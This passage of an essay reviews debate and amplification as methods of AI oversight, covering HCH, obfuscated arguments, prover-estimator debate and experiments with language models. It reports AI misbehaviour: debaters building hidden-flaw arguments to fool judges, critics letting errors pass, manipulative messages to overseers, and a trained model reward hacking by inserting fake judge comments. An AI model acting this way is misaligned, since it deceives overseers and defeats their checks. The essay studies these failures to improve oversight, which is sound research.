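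The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is. That matches the lower bound and is about right for the contract. But the proven upper bound grows with the size of the circuit, so for harder questions it could be 63 or 203. The difference hardly matters in practice, since even 203 bits are easy to read.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had found an even smaller number in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). They imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and proved that if the candidates use the right format, a constant number of randomly chosen bits is enough to decide any PSPACE question with a high chance of being right. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of 20, because they don't count the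 bits the voter reads of the question itself. However, their proof uses the PCP theorem, as Drucker notes, so it doesn't carry over to debates in which the judge has to consult a person.

### What the count leaves out

Nearly all of the judge's 63 bits specify which step to check, and reading them takes a few seconds. The judge's main task is to evaluate that step, which the theorem counts as three bits because the step is a single logic gate. If the step is instead a question like "does this study have a clear methodological flaw?", evaluating it might take an expert a day. Breaking it into simpler steps makes each one faster to judge but makes the full record longer. Whether the debate theorems extend in this form to questions about human values is still open, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues say.

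The verdict also depends entirely on that one step. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of steps, and Alice honestly writes out a million of them. The judge would call about 10,000 of those correct steps wrong, and Bob only has to point to one. A dishonest Alice can likewise put her error where the judge will miss it. If the dishonest debater is skilled, a judge with a 1% error rate could therefore be wrong nearly every time. Having only one step to judge helps with errors caused by haste, since the judge can spend a week on it. It doesn't help with errors the judge would still make after a week, which is why AISI's proposal lets Bob overrule some of the judge's answers.

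Another problem is whether the debaters can do their part. Halving works on computations far too long to write down, but an honest debater has to know what the memory should contain halfway through, and may have to run the whole computation to find out. The 2023 protocol avoids this by having Alice write out every step in a form that a person could judge. That would take her 32 years for the n³ circuit in the table, at a billion values a second.

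An AI may not be able to write out its reasoning in such a form. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that a model learns shortcuts that solve a problem in a few steps, while the version a person could check is as long as all the model's training data. Alice could break her claim into smaller claims and expand only those Bob disputes, but she may then be able to build an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither AI can feasibly find.

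*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this with debaters of limited power, but it needs more human judgements. In its example, Alice's claim is true if most published papers in a field support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a lie if he picks one of them at random. They then debate that paper in the same way. After five such rounds, a person judges one small claim, and the chance that Bob has picked a lie in every round is at least 1 in 1,024. Catching Alice 95% of the time could take about 3,000 debates.

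That is still far better than checking everything, which would take 9.5 billion judgements with 99 papers at each level. But Bob's method fails if Alice says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, because a single lie could then decide the result. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

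The theorems also describe what happens when both AIs play well, which developers would have to train them to do. Chen and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to assume two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. If Bob is weaker than Alice, or has learned that he benefits from letting her mistakes pass, the judge may never hear about the flawed step. According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a developer would need not only debate but also guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

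Debate reduces how much judges need to understand about the work. A novice can tell who won a Go game without understanding the moves, and someone who knows nothing about caffeine research might be able to tell whether a study had a control group. But debate helps little with Christiano's stock market program. Alice could write out all of its arithmetic, and a judge could settle any dispute about it by reading a few dozen bits, but this would show only that the program had run correctly.

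## Whether many short judgements can replace one long one

In a debate, a judge can check just one line of a long argument because the opposing AI picks the line. Amplification, which builds a strong judge out of many weaker ones, instead divides all the lines among different people. If a year of careful thought can be split into fifteen-minute pieces, no single judge needs a year. But if some kinds of thought can't be split, a judge may still have too little time, however many helpers are added.

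Paul Christiano's model of the idea is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines that Hugh has a question-answering machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult it. Asking the machine a question is therefore like asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this the best way he knows to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admits it has plenty of problems.

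The definition is circular. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. The tree makes progress only if each Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks simpler questions. In one commenter's example, the first Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that he could with three smaller results, so he asks for those. The copy who receives the first one splits it again, a copy further down finds his piece easy, and the copies pass their proofs back up. Without a rule like this, more than one pattern of answers can fit the definition. Another commenter worries about an answer that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agrees that someone would have to rule out such cases.

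### Fifteen minutes each

Suppose each person has 15 minutes and may ask ten sub-questions, and the tree has five levels below the top.

| Level | People | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 111,111 | about 27,800 |

The whole tree takes roughly 14 years of full-time work, though nobody spends more than 15 minutes on it. A single path from top to bottom passes through six people and takes an hour and a half, and a judge in a debate would need to follow only one such path. The whole tree could also be finished in about an hour and a half if everyone on a level worked at once. But if each sub-question depends on the answer to the previous one, people have to work one after another, and the tree takes more than three years even if work continues day and night.

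Mistakes add up too. If each person is wrong 1% of the time, the tree will contain about 1,100 wrong answers. The people higher up have to notice the ones that matter within 15 minutes.

### Training an AI to stand in for the tree

Nobody can hire 111,111 copies of Hugh for every question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI towards the same result, which they call iterated amplification. (Shlegeris is the same researcher who later argued that oversight is mainly short of labour.) One round goes like this:

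1. A person receives a question and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current AI answer them.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI trains on the question and the combined answer, so that it learns to do in one step what the team did in several.

The next round uses the improved AI. At first the AI's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can rely on it for parts of slightly harder questions. If every round worked perfectly, a single AI could do the work of the 111,111-person tree after six rounds. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

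Christiano and colleagues tried this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the AI saw a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to say where a given item would be after, for example, 40 shuffles. That question splits into two easier ones: where is the item after 20 shuffles, and where does an item starting there end up after 20 more? Each of these splits again, down to a single shuffle. With this method, called amplification, the AI learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to whatever split the questions, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

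A short program did the splitting, though, because these puzzles divide into parts in an obvious way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They expect people can, since organizing copies of an AI should be easier than organizing staff. The copies can work one after another, they have no conflicting interests, and the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. A team that does slightly better than one copy is enough to train the next AI.

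### One mind for years or many for minutes

Supporters of HCH often describe it as a way to get the benefit of one person thinking for a very long time. In an online discussion of a proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, a defender used the example of buying a house. With unlimited time, you could visit every neighborhood in every city you would consider and check each one for features such as safety, price and things to do. If you had enough clones instead, you could send one to check each feature of each neighborhood. Other clones would combine the reports on each neighborhood into an overall opinion, and a knockout tournament between neighborhoods would pick the winner. With 300 cities, 30 neighborhoods in each and 30 features to check, the first stage would involve 270,000 small jobs.

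A critic in the same discussion saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything remotely like long thought. Nobody in the tree thinks for long, so the comparison assumes that the problem can be split into manageable pieces. The defenders largely conceded this. They treat the comparison as an aid to intuition and say their case requires only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as one expert.

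That is a more modest claim, but it still doesn't account for people learning what to look for as they go. Someone who spends a year looking at houses may decide after 50 visits that walkability matters less than they thought and that a feature they never listed matters more. Each clone starts with the original list. A clone could report that the list seems wrong, but whoever reads the report has the same concepts and 15 minutes to decide whether to change them.

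Christiano himself raises a sharper version of this problem in *Capability amplification* (2019). He asks how a group could write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, if each member can work for only one day and has never learned calculus. The natural approaches need at least one person who understands the theory, and perhaps nothing could teach it to a beginner in a day. The group would then have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly even though no single member understands it, which he says "sounds like a hard problem".

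He was nonetheless fairly hopeful when a commenter on the HCH post asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to other copies and their work. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of thinking. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. Without an answer, the guess is hard to assess.

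A simple example also proves that splitting can't preserve every ability. Suppose Hugh's brain contains a random rule that assigns yes or no to every string of bits. He has to hear the bits one per second, and the only way to learn the rule's answer for a string is to ask him. A copy who lasts 15 minutes can hear 900 bits, so no number of these copies can answer for a string of 901, though one Hugh with an extra second could. Christiano, who devised the example, thinks its importance depends on what the rule is for. The group loses nothing if the rule is just noise, but if it helps Hugh make accurate predictions, the group may do worse than an AI that has learned the same thing.

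### Giving the copies a memory

In a stronger version, called strong HCH, the copies can talk directly and share a memory. Christiano sketches something similar in his relativity essay. A copy can store a large document in the memory and send another copy a reference to it, and any copy can run a program on what is stored there. This helps a great deal with work that is too large for one copy to hold in mind, and in principle it lets the group carry out any computation.

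Strong HCH also makes the original question less clear. Its copies persist after answering, so Hugh can consult the same one again. After a hundred 15-minute consultations, that copy has been thinking for 25 hours, so the group has used a longer judgement.

If the copies keep to short turns, they can carry out a long computation without understanding it, just as someone can work through an AI's arithmetic by hand. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* with the philosopher John Searle's example of a room that conducts conversations in Chinese. The man inside knows no Chinese and only follows rules for handling the symbols. Yudkowsky grants that the whole room understands Chinese, but the man still can't use that understanding to order the dish he wants. Similarly, a group could come to understand relativity, or an AI's plan, without any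 member being able to judge what the group is doing with that understanding.

The HCH tree could overcome each person's lack of time and still leave nobody who understands the work, which is a serious objection to using it as a judge. Christiano's later idea of ascription universality at least offers a way to state what the group as a whole would have to achieve, which is to know everything useful that the AI knows.

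### Programming in ten-minute turns

The first substantial test with people ran from September to November 2018, with help from Ought, a research group that studied how to divide up thinking. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that require some code. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of it. One of these programmers working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

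The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many of the chains stopped before using much more time than a single person would need. The organizers also made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Even so, four solved problems is a poor result for 48 hours of work.

In the longest chain, forty-one people spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the end. By then the program was so large that nobody could find the line in a ten-minute turn. One participant remembers spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The work went better when the previous player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

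These puzzles were within the players' ability, so their failure isn't evidence of the usual kind of comprehension limit. They had plenty of time between them, but no single player had enough to see how the parts fitted together. That counts against the idea that hours can be freely exchanged between people. However, a relay is a crude form of HCH, since the players worked in a line instead of a tree. They were also beginners who had to invent their methods as they went.

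### Has anyone seen an actual company?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks everyone should have expected this result. In a 2022 essay that he describes as a deliberately uncharitable rant, he says that people who have worked at a company with more than a dozen staff know how badly humans split up problems. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He says most real bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but their organizations are still incompetent because coordination and good ways to divide work are scarce.

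Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expects a business owner who is also an expert in contracts to do much better than the pair. He thinks people have no good general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries and strong financial reasons to find one. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. But making AI safe involves many sub-problems, and a single one that people can't divide could make the whole plan fail.

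He also worries about which messages would reach the top of a very large tree. Someone far down might ignore the question and send back an urgent, persuasive message about something else. If the next person finds it persuasive, they pass it up another level. In a big enough tree, people would write many such messages and the catchiest would reach the top, even if everyone meant well.

Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who defended debate against bhauth, gave several reasons why copies of an AI might do better than a company. The copies would be identical and have the same goals, so there would be less politics. Every copy could use the same method of working together, so even a method that took great effort to devise would have to be devised only once. The tree of copies could also be far larger than any organization in history. For example, 100 rounds of iterated amplification with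 two sub-questions each would approximate a team of 2^100 copies. Wentworth liked the second reason best and thought people should test it. He found the third unconvincing because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wentworth's examples are better evidence about politics-free teams than they might appear, because he has worked at startups of about 20 people who shared a goal and didn't compete for credit, and he says they still had plenty of coordination problems. Shah's own forecast of the relay experiment also supports Wentworth. Before anyone had played, Shah wrote that explaining things is hard even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer. He predicted that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder puzzles take more than 50 times as long, though he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

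The two agree that very short turns hinder the work, but disagree about how quickly this effect shrinks as turns get longer. Nobody seems to have measured that. An experiment could give teams the same total hours, split into turns of ten minutes, an hour or a day. The results would be better evidence about HCH than more anecdotes about companies.

### Film reviews in a few hundred characters

Judging a finished argument might be easier to split into small parts than solving a problem. Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about the film critic Roger Ebert's reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then built a case for the claim from smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, typically a few hundred characters, and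 estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges thought any step was probably invalid, the whole claim counted as false.

There were 49 complete arguments and 2,722 judgements. Ought controlled how much the judges could read, rather than how long they took.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% |
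| Sub-claims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 42% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The improvement is encouraging, but Ought chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules lowered the last accuracy figure to 59% or 55%. The difference between the second and third rows may be due to chance. Several judges rated each step, and they disagreed widely.

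Many of the mistakes came from splitting up the task. One film review mocked immature people in their twenties, calling them "rich kids" and "brats". Judges who saw only quotations accepted the false claim that the film featured a group of high-school activists. Anyone who read the whole review could tell the characters were older from scattered hints, such as a mention that one had finished college, but no short quotation would have corrected the judges. In another case, judges failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing, and the opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

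A review of this kind is perhaps 5,000 characters long and takes about four minutes to read. The group was therefore trying to replace a judgement that was already very short, and the judges could understand everything in it. They made mistakes because the relevant information was spread across several pieces. The same can happen with code, as with the Bun bug that depended on how a separate library behaved. Allowing opponents to make their own arguments, as Ought suggested, would probably have fixed some of the errors.

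These are old, small studies, and most of the more recent evidence comes from AI. An open-source toolkit released in 2025 builds automated judges out of small units that check, debate and combine answers. Its judges matched or came close to the best results in content moderation, fact-checking and spotting invented facts, and beat some much larger models. This makes it plausible that dividing up a judgement can help. But the divided judges also used more computing per verdict, so the result doesn't show whether they would beat a single model that used the same amount to think at length.

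### Small pieces as a protection

Keeping the pieces small, even if quality suffers somewhat, can also protect people from harmful messages. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers messages that would make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Asking ten copies of the same person gives no protection, because the argument would work on all ten. He proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument.

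He felt fairly safe with a set of 100 million possible questions, which researchers could search for dangerous ones, and quite unsafe with 10^30. A hundred million is very few, equal to the number of possible two-word messages with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The messages could be somewhat longer if they were limited to ordinary, predictable sentences.

People who may see only this much lose many of their abilities. A good translator reads a whole sentence and often can't explain how the translation came to mind. If no one may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss but hopes the group could still reason its way to almost anything and learn when to trust outside experts, including human translators. But an expert's answer may itself be manipulative, so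 the group would have to decide how much of that risk to take to get the expert's knowledge.

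## Whether a false argument can be made too costly to refute

Breaking an argument into small pieces can also help someone deceive a judge. Debate saves the judge's time only if the honest AI can find the flaw in a false argument with reasonable effort. The 2023 protocol ensures this by having Alice write out every step in a form that a person could judge, which may take far too long. Recursive debate tries to avoid writing out every step.

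In a recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob picks one that he thinks is wrong, she splits only that one, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. Suppose Alice is an AI whose argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. Writing out everything would take a million steps. If Alice explains only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. With a third layer of the same size, she writes 3,000 instead of a billion.

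The saving depends on Bob picking the right step. When the two AIs argued about how many primes there are from 1 to 16, Bob could count the primes in each half himself. In a harder dispute, he may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step of her argument is wrong.

### One false claim among a thousand

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't work out the answers themselves. The researchers fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, debaters used vague words early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so a new rule let opponents question someone who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But the researchers found no fix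 for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Their simplest example comes from number theory. The number N is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A fast test shows that N isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of those 1,000 claims is false. Both AIs know this because they have run the test, but neither can tell which claim it is.

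Bob can only guess which claim is false, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If Alice then splits the interval he picked into 1,000 smaller ones, his chance of guessing right both times is one in a million. If he could always tell which half of a range held the factor, he would find one of the secret primes in about 1,000 halvings. No published method can do that on an ordinary computer for numbers this large.

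Bob could instead explain to the judge why the fast test works. Alice would reply that his proof must also contain a mistake, though she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments. Each debater insists that the other's contains an error, but almost every step that anyone checks is fine. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in a real debate. Bob could point out that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is better evidence for his side.

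They were more worried about the physics debates, where the false arguments had no such giveaway. They thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The general recipe has a neat version in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
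2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the claims is false. It is claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false, and the two cases are equally likely. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

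It is less clear how hard the physics flaws were to find. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find them, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. But mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so capable people can miss a flaw even when they have plenty of time.

Rejecting every long, fragile argument would stop the trick, but it could also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and each had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

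These results made Barnes and Christiano much less optimistic about recursive debate. They had hoped that a debate could test an argument far too large for anyone to write out. They concluded that if the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have checked with that power. In complexity theory, this reduces the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. The honest debater in such a debate runs out of time, even if the judge has plenty.

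The unspoken knowledge that bhauth worried about makes the problem worse. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that an opponent's argument is suspicious without being able to explain why. An AI that has learned from vast amounts of data could often have the same difficulty.

### Questions with planted answers

One possible fix is to let Bob show that Alice is bluffing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a version in which Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy can't answer correctly, Bob may move the debate to his own question, where he can reveal the factor and win.

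The hidden knowledge that lets Bob answer his own question is called a trapdoor. The method works only if he can produce such questions with little computation and Alice's copy can't tell them apart from the ones in her argument. If his primes were unusually small, for instance, she might notice and answer differently.

Some hard questions have no trapdoors. The essay's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles any text into a string of fixed length and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The problem is to find a second text that, when hashed together with a given text, produces a string beginning with 60 zeros. (Bitcoin miners solve puzzles of this kind.) No shortcut is known, so the search takes about 10^18 attempts, or 37 years at a billion a second. Bob can't plant an answer, because he would have to do the same search to find one.

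Planting is easy if the problem is changed slightly, so that the task is to find a text that hashes to a given string. Bob can choose a text, hash it, and ask about the resulting string, which will look as random as any other. This works because he can choose the target after he has chosen the answer, which he often couldn't do in a dispute about medicine or law.

A commenter pointed out that Alice could escape more simply if her copy answered "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against her only if Bob's questions were about as hard as the ones she claims she can answer, and that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully. The primality trick can therefore be beaten, but trapdoors don't give a general method.

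### Making the accuser's uncertainty count

A better repair changes who has to find the flaw. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
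3. Alice picks the sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. The rules also penalize Bob if his estimate for a claim differs from what his estimates for its parts imply, so he can't change his position from one round to the next without a penalty. In the last round, a human judgement replaces his estimates.

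In the prime number example, Bob now says that N is not prime and that exactly one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, with each equally likely to be false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice has to find an estimate of Bob's that is badly wrong. Unless she knows where the factor is, she will almost certainly pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1 percentage points. If she splits that claim's interval into 1,000 smaller ones, his error shrinks to about one in a million. She gains almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

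The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose N is prime, and her only argument is the list of intervals. Bob can again say that one unknown interval contains a factor. Alice knows that every claim is true, but each of his estimates is off by just 0.1 points, so she has no large error to expose. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the dishonest one and rejects both arguments.

Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on every small part being right. Suppose that each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, and that the changes may be linked in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

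Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ · ε

Here ρ (rho) measures how delicate the argument is. ρ is 1,000 for the 1,000 intervals, because a 0.1% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. If the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only about 4.

An honest Bob can still win, on average, against a false argument, whether or not it is stable, so unstable arguments don't make the protocol unsafe. They do make it less useful, because some true claims will lose when nobody can find a stable argument for them. Alice needs only one stable argument, so training should also teach her to look for it. For a piece of code, she might supply so many tests that the case for the code holds up even if Bob doubts several of them.

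The first version of this work, from 2025, contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, such as the probability that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition, published in July 2026, uses the overall probability that each sub-claim is true. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors.

Even the corrected theorem doesn't yet provide a practical method. The bound on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a step. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, and with 99 it is about 10^89, so Alice can't list many at once. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, which the debate was supposed to reveal. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. The theorem also concerns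 Alice's average reward over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict in every debate.

### How ρ sets the price

In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed some of these limits with a protocol of random checks, in which Bob can also win by showing that Alice's argument is too delicate. He has to understand how her answers support the conclusion, but he doesn't have to know which of them are false. If he understands this and plays honestly, he has a known minimum chance of exposing any given false claim, however Alice plays. Alice always wins if she is honest and her argument is sturdy.

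The measure of delicacy is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is another way of defining ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, such that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight the sub-claims can have under this condition. Bob then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers have a combined weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

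The 25% chance in the example of the published papers comes from this. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and a majority is 50, at least 17 of the 66 must be false for the conclusion to be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

If she says that only 50 papers support the idea, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If she says that all 99 do, ρ is 99.

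The cost multiplies with each level of the debate. If every claim splits in the same way for d levels, Bob's chance of still being on a false claim at the end is at least 1 in ρ^d. He would therefore need on the order of ρ^d debates to catch Alice. With three levels the figures are:

| What Alice claims at each level | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 sub-claims are true, and 50 are enough | about 4 | 64 |
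| 50 of 99 sub-claims are true, and 50 are enough | 50 | 125,000 |
| all 99 sub-claims are true, and all are needed | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure is also the number of small claims in the whole tree, so when every part of an argument is essential, the protocol saves no work over checking every claim. Being 95% sure of catching a false claim takes about three times the number of debates in the table, or roughly 190 in the first case and 375,000 in the second.

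A computer could easily process 970,299 small claims. The difference becomes serious in deeper arguments. Suppose an AI can predict 1,000 human judgements a second and the argument has ten levels. Making ρ^10 predictions would take about 17 minutes if ρ is 4, but about three million years if ρ is 50.

To prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, Li and colleagues compare two worlds. Alice's conclusion is true in the first, and the second changes just enough human judgements at the bottom of the tree, only a few, to make it false. A checker who asks about none of the changed judgements sees the same thing in both worlds. The changes can always be chosen so that a checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing them. To be right at least 90% of the time in each world, a checker must therefore ask at least 0.8·ρ^d questions,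 which is 100,000 for the middle row of the table.

This bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob. It assumes that all the small questions are different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Under those conditions, better debating rules won't remove the time barrier for delicate arguments.

The barrier is a lower bound on the combined work of the honest debater and the judge. If Bob checks the entire tree himself, as in the 2023 protocol, he can point to one false claim, and a person has to make only one judgement. Bob then does almost all of the work. The result therefore shows that someone must do an amount of work that may be infeasible, but not that people need unlimited time.

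One obvious way around the bound is to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, since the theorem applies to a particular way of splitting up the claim. The other is to use some structure in human judgement to infer something about many answers from a few. Li and colleagues leave this possibility open but doubt that the algebra behind IP = PSPACE will provide such structure.

Like Chen and colleagues, they think that conclusions based on fuzzy judgements ought to be robust anyway. But some of the most important claims in overseeing AI are that every part of something is fine, such as "no line of this program contains a back door", and the most natural arguments for such claims are as delicate as possible. Barnes and Christiano also believe that many important decisions have no justification that is either short or robust enough. Mathematical sub-claims tend to be delicate too, so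 Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling them with machine-checkable proofs and using debate for the fuzzier ones.

### Debates between real models

Experiments with language models have so far tested much simpler debates than these. In most, one AI proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and a weaker AI judges. These experiments can show whether criticism from a capable model helps a judge that would otherwise be fooled, but not how a deep recursive debate would go.

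In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used models without training them to debate. A strong model solved a problem in programming, logic or mathematics, and a second copy decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge sometimes saw only the solution, or the solution followed by the first model's speeches defending it. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, and 1 is perfect.

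Debate beat self-defence in five of the eight combinations of task and models:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | With self-defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
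| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The first three gains are large. In the last row, though, the judge did just as well by reading the solution alone, so debate only avoided the harm that the self-defence caused. Judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted, because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

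The judges often seem to have trusted the critic without checking its claims. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, though part of that drop probably occurs because the critic goes wrong on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues conclude in their paper on the earlier experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treats its criticisms as claims to verify. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges became much less likely to verify anything once a critic had spoken.

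Rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing, which matters because the theorems rely on many rounds, each of which narrows the dispute. A commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent and is closer to an assistant for the judge. That seems right. An honest second opinion can be useful, but that doesn't show how debate would work against an AI that is trying to win with a false argument.

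Training is a harder test of the judge, because the debaters can learn to raise their reward by exploiting its mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed during the experiment.

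Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic that trained alongside it, the model peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The higher peak is a modest gain, but the stability is more important because, on a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

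These results depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit makes it harder to explain a subtle error, and an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may have a lot to explain.

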